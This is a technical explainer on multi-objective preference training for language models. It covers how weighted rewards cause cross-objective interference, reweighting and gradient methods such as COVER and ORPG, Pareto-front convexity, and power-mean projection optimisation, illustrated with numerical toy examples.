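The DPO model nevertheless did better on TruthfulQA, the team's measure of correctness. Its score rose from 0.603 before preference training to 0.632, while the PPO model's fell to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight in the PPO model's reward. Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the DPO result to the close link between helpfulness and correctness. They suspect that PPO did worse because its training prompts included few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

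## Why can an objective get worse when its weight is positive?

A weighted sum rises whenever the weighted gains on some objectives exceed the weighted losses on others, so training on it can lower an objective that has a positive weight. Lu and Jiang's *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) calls this cross-objective interference. It occurs when one objective's score falls from a peak during training while another objective keeps improving. Lu and Jiang ignore falls within the usual noise between measurements or smaller than 15% of the objective's range during training.

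An objective can get worse even when training works as intended. In the locked-car example with weights of (0.7, 0.3), training lowers average harmlessness from 1.07 to 0.65 because the weights favour helpfulness. The definition covers both losses like this one, which follow from the weights, and losses that better training would have avoided.

### How one step changes each objective

Lu and Jiang analyse a small step that multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η·r_d) and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the exact solution for a single reward, with the current policy in place of the reference policy and 1/η in place of β. For a small step size η, their local covariance law gives the effect on objective m:

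change in E[r_m] ≈ η·Cov(r_m, r_d)

This resembles the earlier formula for how the final optimum shifts with the weights, but here the covariance is over the current policy's responses to each prompt and predicts the next step. For a weighted sum, the covariance expands to

Cov(r_m, r_d) = d_m·Var(r_m) + Σ_{j≠m} d_j·Cov(r_m, r_j)

A positive weight makes the first term positive, but the other terms can be negative and outweigh it. At the start of training in the locked-car example, each reward has a variance of 0.68 and their covariance is −0.66. For harmlessness, the law gives 0.3 × 0.68 − 0.7 × 0.66 = −0.26, so harmlessness falls from the first step. It would rise only if its weight were more than 0.49.

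Lu and Jiang's simplest case is a prompt with two likely responses, one good and one bad by the standard of objective m. If p is the probability of the bad response and s is the combined score, then

Cov(r_m, s) = p(1−p)·(r_good − r_bad)·(s_good − s_bad)

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem with either a worked solution, which scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, or a bare guess, which scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, the combined reward is 0.4 for the worked solution and 0.6 for the guess. If both responses are equally likely, the covariance between accuracy and the combined reward is 0.25 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.05. A step with η = 1 lowers accuracy from 0.50 to 0.45, as the law predicts. After ten steps, accuracy has fallen to 0.12, while the average combined reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.58.

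With only two responses, the covariance keeps the same sign throughout. A third response allows accuracy to rise first and fall later. Suppose the model starts out rambling 80% of the time, which scores 0 on both objectives:

| Step | Rambling | Worked solution | Bare guess | Average score | Covariance for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.030 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.36 | +0.009 |
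| 10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.57 | −0.019 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 | −0.004 |

A response gains probability only while its score is above the current average. The worked solution scores 0.4, which is well above average while most responses are rambling. Once guesses become common enough to raise the average above 0.4, the worked solution starts to lose probability, even though the weights and rewards haven't changed.

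### Nine ways of combining three objectives

Lu and Jiang tested nine existing algorithms for this pattern. Five of them combine rewards: a weighted sum with equal weights, a Lagrangian method that sets minimum scores for some objectives, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation (which shifts weight to objectives far below their best score so far), PAMA and dynamic reward weighting. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) combine the objectives' separate losses or gradients.

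The main test used MATH-500, a set of math problems, with three pass-or-fail rewards. Accuracy required the correct final answer. Clarity required a final answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then". Conciseness required an answer shorter than the average answer so far in training. That average falls as answers get shorter, so the reward keeps favoring even shorter ones.

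On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy rose early and then fell under eight of the nine algorithms, while clarity and conciseness improved. The ninth, PAMA, failed to learn the task. To check whether reinforcement learning was simply unstable, Lu and Jiang also trained the model on accuracy alone. These are averages over three runs:

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens per answer |
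|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Most of the fall therefore comes from training on the objectives together. But the second model is better under the equal weights that Lu and Jiang chose, since its three scores average 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the model trained on accuracy alone. The comparison is rough because each run measures conciseness against its own earlier answers. Still, maximizing an equally weighted sum may require much of the loss in accuracy, even if few developers would want it.

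The same procedure gave different results on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Only the plain weighted sum interfered, with accuracy falling 0.20 from its peak. PAMA again failed to learn, and the other seven algorithms improved all three objectives. Each algorithm was run only once, however, and the plain weighted sum did not interfere on this model when Lu and Jiang repeated the test with GRPO. The difference between model families is better supported. Across three small models, 19 of the 30 runs interfered, and 18 of those were on the two Qwen2.5 models. The split was nearly the same with GRPO.

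Objectives can interfere with each other in larger models too. With dynamic reward weighting, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base. On other tasks, training with the plain weighted sum cut the share of working programs from 57% to 42% as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. It also shortened news summaries from 44 tokens to about four.

### How well the theory fits

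The covariance law explains some of these results. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, one reward counted words up to 150 as a stand-in for helpfulness, and another favoured short answers. The covariance between the word-count reward and the combined score was negative on 42% of training prompts. The word-count reward fell by 0.04, while the instruction-following score rose by 0.19.

On MATH-500, however, accuracy still fell from its peak even though its covariance was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law describing only a single step. That can't be the whole explanation, because small steps that each raise accuracy would add up to a rise. A more likely reason is that the law treats each prompt separately, while a real update changes parameters that all prompts share. Learning to be brief on an easy problem can then shorten the answer to a hard one. Also,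 the covariances were measured on training problems, while accuracy was measured on test problems.

Lu and Jiang explain the differences between models by the shape of the combined reward as a function of the model's parameters. Training follows the slope of this function in small steps, so it can stall where the slope is nearly flat, even if the score is far below its maximum. They derive conditions under which the slope stays steep until the score is close to its maximum. These conditions are easier to meet if the model already gives the best response a reasonable probability p, if that response has a high combined score, and if the updates for its individual tokens reinforce one another instead of cancelling out. The conditions depend on p through p/(1−p), which is 1 for a response the model gives half the time and about 0.01 for one it gives 1% of the time. A model that rarely writes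 short, clear and correct solutions may therefore stall while its solutions are short and clear but still wrong.

This is still a hypothesis. The quantities involved require too much computation to calculate for a real language model, and a training method based on an approximation to them did not help. A steep slope would not rule out interference either, since the combined reward can reach its maximum while one objective gets worse.

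### Raising a weight when its covariance is low

Lu and Jiang propose a remedy called COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting). At each step, it measures the covariance between each objective's reward and the strength with which the update pushes each response up or down. It keeps a running average c̄_m of this covariance and raises the weight λ_m if the average is below a target c*_m:

log λ_m ← log λ_m + 0.05·max(0, c*_m − c̄_m)

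A shortfall of 0.1 raises the weight by about 0.5% per step. COVER never lowers a weight, but an objective's share of the total falls if other weights rise. When every covariance meets its target, training continues with an ordinary weighted sum using the current weights. The table shows the effect of the target for accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, averaged over three runs.

| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Tokens per answer |
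|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain weighted sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and a target within that range did not help. The targets that did help were too high for the covariance to reach, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step. With these targets, COVER works more like a schedule for moving weight to accuracy than like a floor. With the highest target, accuracy gained 0.077 and conciseness lost 0.100, while clarity was already close to its maximum. A developer who really wanted the original equal weights would slightly prefer the model trained without COVER, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

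A fixed increase in the weight on accuracy might have done as well. Lu and Jiang tested this on IFEval by fixing the weights at their averages from COVER training. The score for following instructions was lower with the fixed weights than with COVER (0.676 against 0.714), but the word-count reward was higher (0.764 against 0.729). These results are only weak evidence that the timing of the changes matters.

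COVER works best when an objective declines slowly. With COVER, the proportion of working programs fell by 0.090 instead of 0.141, again by giving up some brevity. COVER could not prevent the decline in the news summaries, whose coverage of the reference summary nearly halved within ten steps, before COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight above 35%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only a target of 0.10 reliably helped, and a target of 0.40 made the early fall in accuracy worse.

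### Dynamic reward weighting

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, which preceded COVER, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that models learn some objectives much faster than others, so training with fixed weights keeps putting effort into objectives that have stopped improving. They propose two methods that adjust training as it proceeds.

The first keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the combined reward by

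0.5 + 1.5·tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest version of the model adds to the best versions so far. The multiplier is 0.5 if the latest version adds nothing, and it approaches 2 for a very large gain. It is the same for every response in a batch, so it changes the strength of the update but not the balance between objectives. In standard GRPO it should have no effect at all, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The differences that Lu and colleagues report with GRPO, such as 85.0% accuracy against 83.2% for fixed weights, are therefore probably chance.

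The second method changes the weights themselves. If g_i is the gradient of objective i, each step computes

I_i = g_i · Σ_k g_k

then multiplies w_i by exp(η·I_i/μ), where η is the learning rate and μ limits how fast the weights move, and rescales the weights to sum to one. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it also improves the others. Take the gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1) from the earlier DPO example, now for rewards to be increased. They give I_1 = 6 and I_2 = −1. With η/μ = 0.05, equal weights become 0.59 and 0.41.

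In this example, equal weights already lower the second objective, and the new weights lower it almost twice as fast. This happens because the method chooses weights to improve the unweighted sum of all the objectives. It needs no stated preferences only because it counts one unit of every reward equally.

Lu and colleagues tested the second method on Qwen3-8B with the same kinds of objectives (accuracy, conciseness and clarity). The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. With GRPO, the best versions of the model averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens. The most accurate of three fixed weightings had the same accuracy but used 831 tokens. Gains were limited on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shortening answers reduced accuracy. As in the later results on Qwen2.5, the method did not prevent interference on the models most prone to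 it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a simpler signal. They normalise each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then multiply its weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the objective's average reward as a fraction of the maximum and γ controls the strength of the effect. With γ = 1 and equal initial weights, correctness at 40% of its maximum gets 12 times the weight of brevity at 95%. In mathematics, the method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on one training run. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that the updates can still reverse earlier gains, because the method doesn't protect what the model has already learned. If an objective can't reach its maximum reward, the method also keeps favouring it after it has stopped improving.

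### Changing the gradients instead

Other methods look for conflict between gradients. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, which means that a small step along one makes the other objective worse. PCGrad, a 2020 method from multi-task learning, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g_1′ = g_1 − (g_1·g_2/‖g_2‖²)·g_2

and likewise for g_2. For (3, 0) and (−1, 1), the results are (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1). Their sum, (1.5, 2.5), improves both objectives. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies this correction to each module of the network separately, because conflict varies a great deal between modules.

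In reinforcement learning, however, there may be little conflict to remove. Lu and Jiang found that the gradients of their three objectives were mostly weakly aligned and became nearly perpendicular as training went on. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) offers an explanation for a related result with separate tasks. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt. This cancels the part of the gradient that the responses share, and the remaining parts from different tasks overlap little. Interference can therefore build up without the gradient conflict that these methods are designed to detect.

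Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, therefore also adjust gradients that agree. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other, it dominates their sum. ORPG can move the ratio part of the way from 9:1 towards 3:1, and moves it further when the gradients point in similar directions. For gradients that conflict, it uses PCGrad, or a one-sided version that leaves the gradient of a priority objective untouched. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on helpfulness and harmlessness:

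| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG (both) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Nearly all the gain comes from rebalancing. No conflicts occurred in the first two runs, so the small difference between them is noise. ORPG also did better than CAGrad, which Chen and colleagues adapted for DPO.

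### What moving weights give up

With fixed weights, a developer knows what the final model should maximise and how much of one objective it should give up for another. If a method changes the weights or gradients during training, the starting weights no longer describe that trade-off, and the final weights describe only the last few steps. MGDA, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues adapted for DPO, doesn't use the developer's preferences between objectives.

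In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to take the user's preferences into account again. Their basic method, GAPO, rescales the gradients before running MGDA, because otherwise the shortest gradient dominates, and it often belongs to an objective with little left to gain. On HH-RLHF prompts, Mistral-7B scored 12.6 for helpfulness and 9.8 for harmlessness with GAPO, compared with 10.9 and 8.2 with MGDA. A second version, P-GAPO, scales every gradient to length one and adds them up using the user's weights.

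These weights apply to the directions of the gradients, not to the rewards. If the gradients have lengths 3 and 1.4, scaling both to length one and weighting them 0.7 and 0.3 is equivalent to giving the original gradients 52% and 48% of the weight. With two objectives, the gradients point in opposite directions when no step can improve both. A weighted sum of rewards can settle at such a point because the gradients' lengths balance the weights. With both lengths set to one, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 leave a net push of 0.4 towards the first objective. In theory, the policy keeps moving until it reaches the optimum for that objective alone, so the balance the user gets depends on when training stops.

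## Which trade-offs can no fixed direction reach?

In the locked-car example, the locksmith answer scored 1.2 on both objectives, and it was the best response for any helpfulness weight w between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose it scores only 0.9 on both:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full instructions | 2 | 0 | 2w |
| B, locksmith answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
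| C, refusal | 0 | 2 | 2(1−w) |

Neither A nor C dominates B, so B is Pareto-optimal among the three. But the larger of 2w and 2(1−w) is always at least 1, so no non-negative weights make B the best response. A Pareto-optimal outcome is called supported if some non-negative weights give it the highest weighted sum, and unsupported otherwise. B is unsupported because it lies below the straight line from A to C on a plot of the two rewards.

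Many researchers have treated such dents as a basic weakness of weighted sums. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lu, Herman and Yu trace this view to a belief, held for more than a decade, that an agent's possible average rewards form an irregular shape. They prove that the shape has no dents if policies can randomise. In the example, a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time averages (1, 1), which beats B on both objectives.

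### Why randomising removes the dents

Take any two policies, π₁ and π₂. A third policy flips a biased coin for each prompt and answers as π₁ with probability λ and as π₂ otherwise:

π(y|x) = λ·π₁(y|x) + (1−λ)·π₂(y|x)

These probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, so π is a valid policy. Its average reward on objective i is

E_π[r_i] = Σ_y π(y|x)·r_i(x,y) = λ·E_π₁[r_i] + (1−λ)·E_π₂[r_i]

and the same holds after averaging over prompts. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the policy's point moves along the straight line between the points of π₁ and π₂. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the line between any two of its points, which is the definition of a convex set.

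A language model can reproduce a random choice between two policies without a separate coin flip. At each token, it mixes the two policies' probabilities, giving more weight to the policy that was more likely to have written the text so far. Other agents may return to the same state many times, and mixing their action probabilities in each state does not simply average the policies' total rewards. Lu, Herman and Yu therefore need a longer proof for the general case, though they note that the result also follows from older work on constrained decision processes.

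Because the achievable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights. Let v be the point of a Pareto-optimal policy. No achievable point is better than v on every objective, so the achievable set does not overlap with the set of points better than v on every objective. Both sets are convex, so a straight line can separate them (a plane if there are three objectives). This line passes through v. Let d be the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the better points. No entry of d can be negative, because a large enough improvement on that objective would then move a better point to the other side of the line. So d is a list of non-negative weights, and no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than v.

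With a finite number of responses, the achievable set is a polytope, a shape with corners and flat sides. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that strictly positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy in this case, but that this can fail if policies cannot randomise. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that agents that keep long-run average costs low need little randomising. For K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can achieve the optimum for any goal that always prefers a lower cost.

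### What a KL penalty changes

Jiang and colleagues extend the result to training with a KL penalty, which they include in each objective, as in the scores J_i above. Every Pareto-optimal combination of these scores is then the optimum for some weights, and each choice of weights has only one optimum. Their proof assumes that β is positive, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the policy reaches every state with at least some minimum probability.

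The last condition is awkward for a model that writes one token at a time, because each state is then a prompt plus the text so far, and the model will almost never write most of the possible texts. If a whole response counts as one action, the only states are the prompts, which avoids the problem. The guarantee also applies only to the penalised scores. As the earlier example showed, a model on the front for those scores can fall short of the front for the raw rewards.

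If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, training with the penalty still makes response B, the locksmith answer, less common, whatever the weights. With equal weights and β = 0.5, the trained policy gives A and C 35% of the time each and B 29%. No other weights give B a larger share at this β. A weaker penalty lowers B's share, and a stronger one only brings it closer to a third.

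### Average rewards and single responses

The coin-flipping policy gives half its users full instructions for getting into a car that may not be theirs and refuses the other half. It never tells anyone how to find a locksmith. Its average scores are (1, 1), but no single response scores close to that.

Whether this counts as a compromise depends on when the averaging happens. Consider a user who judges a response by its weaker side, so that its value is the smaller of its two rewards:

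| Policy | Value of the average rewards | Average value of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A or C with equal chance | 1 | 0 |

The coin flip is better than B if the user values the averages, and much worse if the user values each response. With a weighted sum, the two columns would always match. So if helpfulness and harmlessness trade off at a constant rate, B is a poor response and training should avoid it. Someone who prefers B to both A and C does not value responses by a weighted sum, so the convexity proof is of no use to them.

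Averages are the right measure for some purposes. A provider may care about the total harm across millions of conversations, which depends only on the average. Because the averages cover many prompts, a policy can also reach (1, 1) without randomising, by answering half the questions with A and the rest with C. This is sensible if the first half come from people who have plainly locked themselves out, but if the prompts give no reason to treat them differently, it is no better for users than a coin flip.

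In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) objects that randomised policies may be hard to explain to practitioners because they leave part of a decision, such as which treatment a patient gets, to a random-number generator. Language models already sample their responses, but choosing randomly between two phrasings is easier to defend than choosing randomly between giving instructions and refusing. Developers can also switch off sampling by always taking the most probable token. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% would then give only A, and would no longer achieve the average rewards that justified the mixture.

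A developer who wants B can apply the user's standard to each response before averaging, by scoring the response with the smaller of its two rewards. That score is a single reward, so ordinary RLHF can train on it, and B then scores 0.9 while the others score 0. The reward that gave credit for brevity only when an answer was correct worked the same way. But taking the smaller reward makes sense only if the two rewards are on comparable scales, which fitted reward models do not guarantee.

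### Why training can still miss part of the front

The convexity proof assumes that the coin-flipping policy is available. A network with limited capacity may be able to imitate π₁ and π₂ but not a mixture of them. As a toy case, take a model with a single parameter θ that gives A, B and C with probabilities in the ratio

e^θ : 10 : e^(−θ)

Raising θ raises average helpfulness and lowers average harmlessness, so every setting is Pareto-optimal among the policies this model can represent. At θ = 0, the model averages 0.92 on both objectives. Yet without a KL penalty, no weights select that setting or any other in the middle. The weighted score of a setting is an average of the scores of A, B and C, and B always scores below the better of the other two, so training drives θ towards one extreme or the other. This model's Pareto front curves inward, although the front for the set of all policies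 does not.

In the same model, imperfect optimisation can lead towards C even when A scores higher. With a weight of 0.52 on helpfulness, A scores 1.04 and C scores 0.96. Training that starts at θ = 0 moves towards A. Training that starts at θ = −1 moves towards C, because a small step towards A mostly replaces refusals with B, which scores lower. A developer who saw only the result might conclude that the weights did not work.

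Training can also distort a measured front. The humour–helpfulness front collapsed when Lee and colleagues trained mostly on balanced weights, but recovered when they drew most of the weights from near the extremes. The rewards were the same both times, so the choice of training weights caused the gap in the front.

Flat stretches of the front cause a different difficulty. In the example with A, B and C and no penalty, every mixture of A and C has a weighted score of 1 when w = 0.5. At 0.51 the only optimum is A, and at 0.49 it is C. Nearly all weights therefore lead to a corner, and the one weight that allows a mixture does not determine which mixture training finds. Lu, Herman and Yu give this as one of two main reasons why weighted-sum algorithms have found so few trade-offs. The other is that most of these algorithms favour deterministic policies, which can reach only the corners.

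One remedy is to add a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its choices more widely. Each set of positive weights then has exactly one optimal combination of scores, which shifts smoothly as the weights change. The KL penalty already used in preference training has the same effect, but the scores shift more sharply when the penalty is weaker. Raising the weight w from 0.45 to 0.55 moves average helpfulness from 0.83 to 1.11 at penalty strength β = 0.5, from 0.31 to 1.67 at β = 0.1, and from 0 to 2 with no penalty.

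Lu, Herman and Yu tested the entropy term on four simulated robots, training each policy to follow many different weights. Policies trained with the term learned faster and performed better than those from three versions of earlier weighted-sum methods, and their results varied less between runs than those of the closest competitor. But on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the largest of the four entropy strengths tested lowered final performance, because the policy was optimising an objective too far from the original rewards.

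Lu and Jiang object in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that these guarantees need strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability. Convexity itself needs only the freedom to randomise, but their warning is fair for training, where stability matters because an algorithm has to find the point that corresponds to given weights.

Another way to choose a point on a flat stretch is to replace the weighted sum with Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues recommend. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value on each objective. In the example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give the mixture that averages (1.2, 0.8), and other weights would give other mixtures. When applied to averages like this, the method still mixes A and C and never gives B.

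When an objective has zero weight, options that differ only on that objective are tied, which is the other kind of tie noted earlier. Any positive weight on the objective breaks the tie. While the weight is zero, adding a KL penalty makes the optimum unique but does not favour the better option, because the ratio of the two options' probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy.

### Evidence from language models

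Two papers from May 2026 seem to disagree about how well weighted sums explore a language model's Pareto front. In *A Tale of Two Problems*, Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026) call the exploration "highly irregular" and attribute this to the problem's non-convexity. Jiang and colleagues, who introduced SURF, obtained an orderly series of trade-offs on Reddit summaries.

Zhang, Oh and colleagues studied a bilevel problem, in which an inner optimisation fine-tunes a model on a mixture of datasets and an outer one adjusts the mixture so that the model does well on several validation sets. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with adapters on two datasets, one of higher-rated and one of lower-rated answers from HelpSteer. The five validation sets contained answers rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. In each run, one objective had a weight of 0.96 and the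 other four had 0.01 each. With two existing bilevel algorithms that used a weighted sum, favouring an objective did not reliably give the best result on it. Their own method, which uses a form of Tchebycheff scalarisation, behaved more predictably.

A dent in the front cannot explain this result. Let f_1 be the loss on the favoured objective, x* the exact optimum of the weighted sum and x any other available solution. Because x* has the lowest weighted loss,

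f_1(x*) − f_1(x) ≤ (1/96)·Σ_{j≠1} (f_j(x) − f_j(x*))

If another solution beats the optimum on the favoured objective, the gap is therefore at most 1/96 of the optimum's total advantage on the other four. This holds for a front of any shape. Unless that advantage is very large, an exact optimiser would come close to the best possible result on the objective with a weight of 0.96. The irregular results are better evidence that the two algorithms did not find the optimum than that the front has dents. Even when the front has no dents, a loss can be non-convex in a network's parameters and so hard to minimise.

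The comparison also changes more than the scalarisation, because the researchers' method handles the inner problem differently. They did not run the two older algorithms with Tchebycheff scalarisation, which they say would be difficult to add. The scores were based on how well the model predicted stored answers, so the test provides little evidence about reinforcement learning on reward models. The weights were always extreme, so the test did not cover the middle of the front, where a weighted sum would be most likely to miss a compromise.

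The SURF experiment is closer to MORLHF, and it shows that different weights can lead a small model to distinct trade-offs on one task. But every model in the series was trained with a weighted sum, and Jiang and colleagues did not build a dense reference front because it would have taken more computation than they had. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the model could also produce unsupported trade-offs. For two mathematical test problems whose fronts are known to be non-convex, they replaced the weighted sum with Tchebycheff scalarization.

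A direct test would use a method other than a weighted sum to look for a model that no other model dominates, but that has a lower weighted sum than some other model at every choice of weights. It would also need to report the rewards of individual responses, because a model that always gives a moderate answer can have the same average rewards as one that alternates between extremes.

### Goals that no fixed weights express

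Even on a front with no dents, a weighted sum cannot express a minimum standard. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average harmlessness is at least 1.2. In the example with β = 0.5, a weight of 0.418 on helpfulness gives exactly that average. But the developer can find this weight only by training and measuring, and it stops working if the rewards change. If the full instructions scored 3 for helpfulness instead of 2, average harmlessness would fall to 0.91 under the same weights, and the developer would need new weights to meet the same goal.

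A minimum for every response is harder still. A rule that no response may score below 0.5 on harmlessness would allow B and exclude A, but a weighted sum lets enough helpfulness make up for any amount of harm. Lowering the weight on helpfulness makes A rarer, mostly by making refusals more common. At β = 0.1 and a helpfulness weight of 0.38, the policy gives A less than 1% of the time, but it refuses 96% of the time and recommends a locksmith only 3%. Removing A from the reference policy and training with equal weights would also favour refusals over B, by 2.7 to 1, because C still scores 1 and B 0.9.

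A developer may also want to raise whichever average reward is lowest, or to value each further gain in helpfulness less than the one before. How much one objective counts against another then depends on how well the policy already scores on each, which no fixed direction allows. For goals that concern average rewards, Xiong and Singh's projection optimisation changes the direction during training.

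## Can a sequence of directions serve a goal that is not a weighted sum?

Xiong and Singh use a family of functions called power means to express goals such as raising whichever score is lowest. Their algorithm, projection optimisation, works toward these goals by solving a series of weighted-sum problems, changing the direction from round to round. They posted the paper in February 2025 and published it that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

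### Power means

Let z_i be a policy's average reward on objective i minus the KL penalty, which is the J_i of earlier sections. The power mean is

M_p(z) = (Σ_i α_i z_i^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

where the weights α_i are positive and add up to one. The exponent p controls how much one low score pulls down the result. At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary weighted sum. As p approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to −∞ it becomes the lowest of the scores, whatever the weights.

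The table compares a lopsided policy that scores (2, 0.5) with a balanced one that scores (1.1, 1.1), using equal weights.

| p | Lopsided policy | Balanced policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| −1 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| −∞ (limit) | 0.50 | 1.10 |

The exchange rate between objectives now depends on the scores. For a small change, one unit of objective 1 is worth

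(α_1/α_2)·(z_2/z_1)^(1−p)

units of objective 2. At p = −1, a unit of the lopsided policy's stronger objective is worth only a sixteenth of a unit of its weaker one. At p = 1 the scores drop out of the formula, leaving the fixed rate of a weighted sum.

Power means also depend on the zero point of each reward, whereas adding a constant to a reward has no effect on training under a weighted sum. For example, the scores (1, 4) and (2, 2) have the same geometric mean, but adding 1 to every score puts the first pair ahead, by 3.16 to 3. Most power means also make no sense for negative scores, which can easily arise once the penalty is part of the score. In the locked-car example with β = 0.5, a policy trained on harmlessness alone has an average helpfulness of 0.23 and a penalty of 0.29, so its helpfulness score is −0.06. Xiong and Singh's convention of fixing the average reward under a baseline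 policy therefore matters here, because a different baseline can change which policy is best.

### The loop

Projection optimisation turns the power mean into a target. The developer picks a level c, and the target set W contains every score vector whose power mean is at least c. With two objectives, W is a region in the upper right of the plot. Its edge is straight at p = 1, bends inwards as p falls, and becomes a right-angled corner at p = −∞. For every p ≤ 1 the region is convex. The algorithm looks for a policy whose scores are as close to W as possible:

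1. Choose any starting direction.
2. Find the best policy for the weighted sum at the current direction, using MOP.
3. Measure that policy's reward vector, with the KL penalty subtracted.
4. Average it with the vectors from all earlier rounds.
5. Find the point of W nearest to this average.
6. Take the line from the average to that point as the next direction, rescale it so that its entries add up to one, and return to step 2.

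If the average is already inside W, the policy has met the goal and the loop can stop.

In the original locked-car example, the locksmith answer scores 1.2 on both objectives, and β is still 0.5. Suppose the developer wants to raise the worse objective as far as possible and sets c = 2, so W contains every point with at least 2 on both. The first direction is (0.7, 0.3). The best policy for this direction averages 1.50 on helpfulness and 0.65 on harmlessness. Subtracting its penalty of 0.08 from each average gives (1.42, 0.57). The nearest point of W is the corner (2, 2), so the policy falls short by 0.58 on helpfulness and 1.43 on harmlessness. Dividing each shortfall by their total gives the next direction, (0.29, 0.71).

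Training in that direction produces a much more cautious policy, with scores of (0.54, 1.43). These scores are as lopsided as the first policy's, but the average of the two policies' scores is (0.98, 1.00). The remaining gaps are 1.02 and 1.00, so the third direction weights the objectives almost equally.

| Round | Direction | Scores this round | Average so far | Gap to (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
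| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (1.42, 0.57) | (1.42, 0.57) | (0.58, 1.43) |
| 2 | (0.29, 0.71) | (0.54, 1.43) | (0.98, 1.00) | (1.02, 1.00) |
| 3 | (0.51, 0.49) | (1.09, 1.06) | (1.02, 1.02) | (0.98, 0.98) |

The best possible result here is 1.08 on both objectives, which equal weights achieve.

At p = 1, the same loop never changes direction after the first projection. The edge of W is then the straight line Σ α_i z_i = c, and the shortest path to a straight line is perpendicular to it, so the path from the average points along α wherever the average lies. The procedure reduces to one weighted-sum problem with weights α, so MOP alone is enough for a linear goal.

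### Why the average approaches the target

A short argument shows how fast the loop works when some policy does meet the target. Let a_t be the average after t rounds, w_t the nearest point of W, and D_t the distance between them. Draw the line through w_t perpendicular to the new direction. Because W is convex, all of it lies on or beyond this line, including the scores of the policy that meets the target. The next round's policy is the best one along the new direction, so its scores v also lie on or beyond the line. In symbols,

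(a_t − w_t)·(v − w_t) ≤ 0

The new average is (t·a_t + v)/(t + 1). Expanding its squared distance from w_t and dropping the term that can't be positive gives

(t + 1)²·D_{t+1}² ≤ t²·D_t² + R²

where R is an upper limit on the distance from any round's scores to w_t. Adding this up over T rounds gives D_T ≤ R/√T. Four times as many rounds therefore halve the guaranteed distance.

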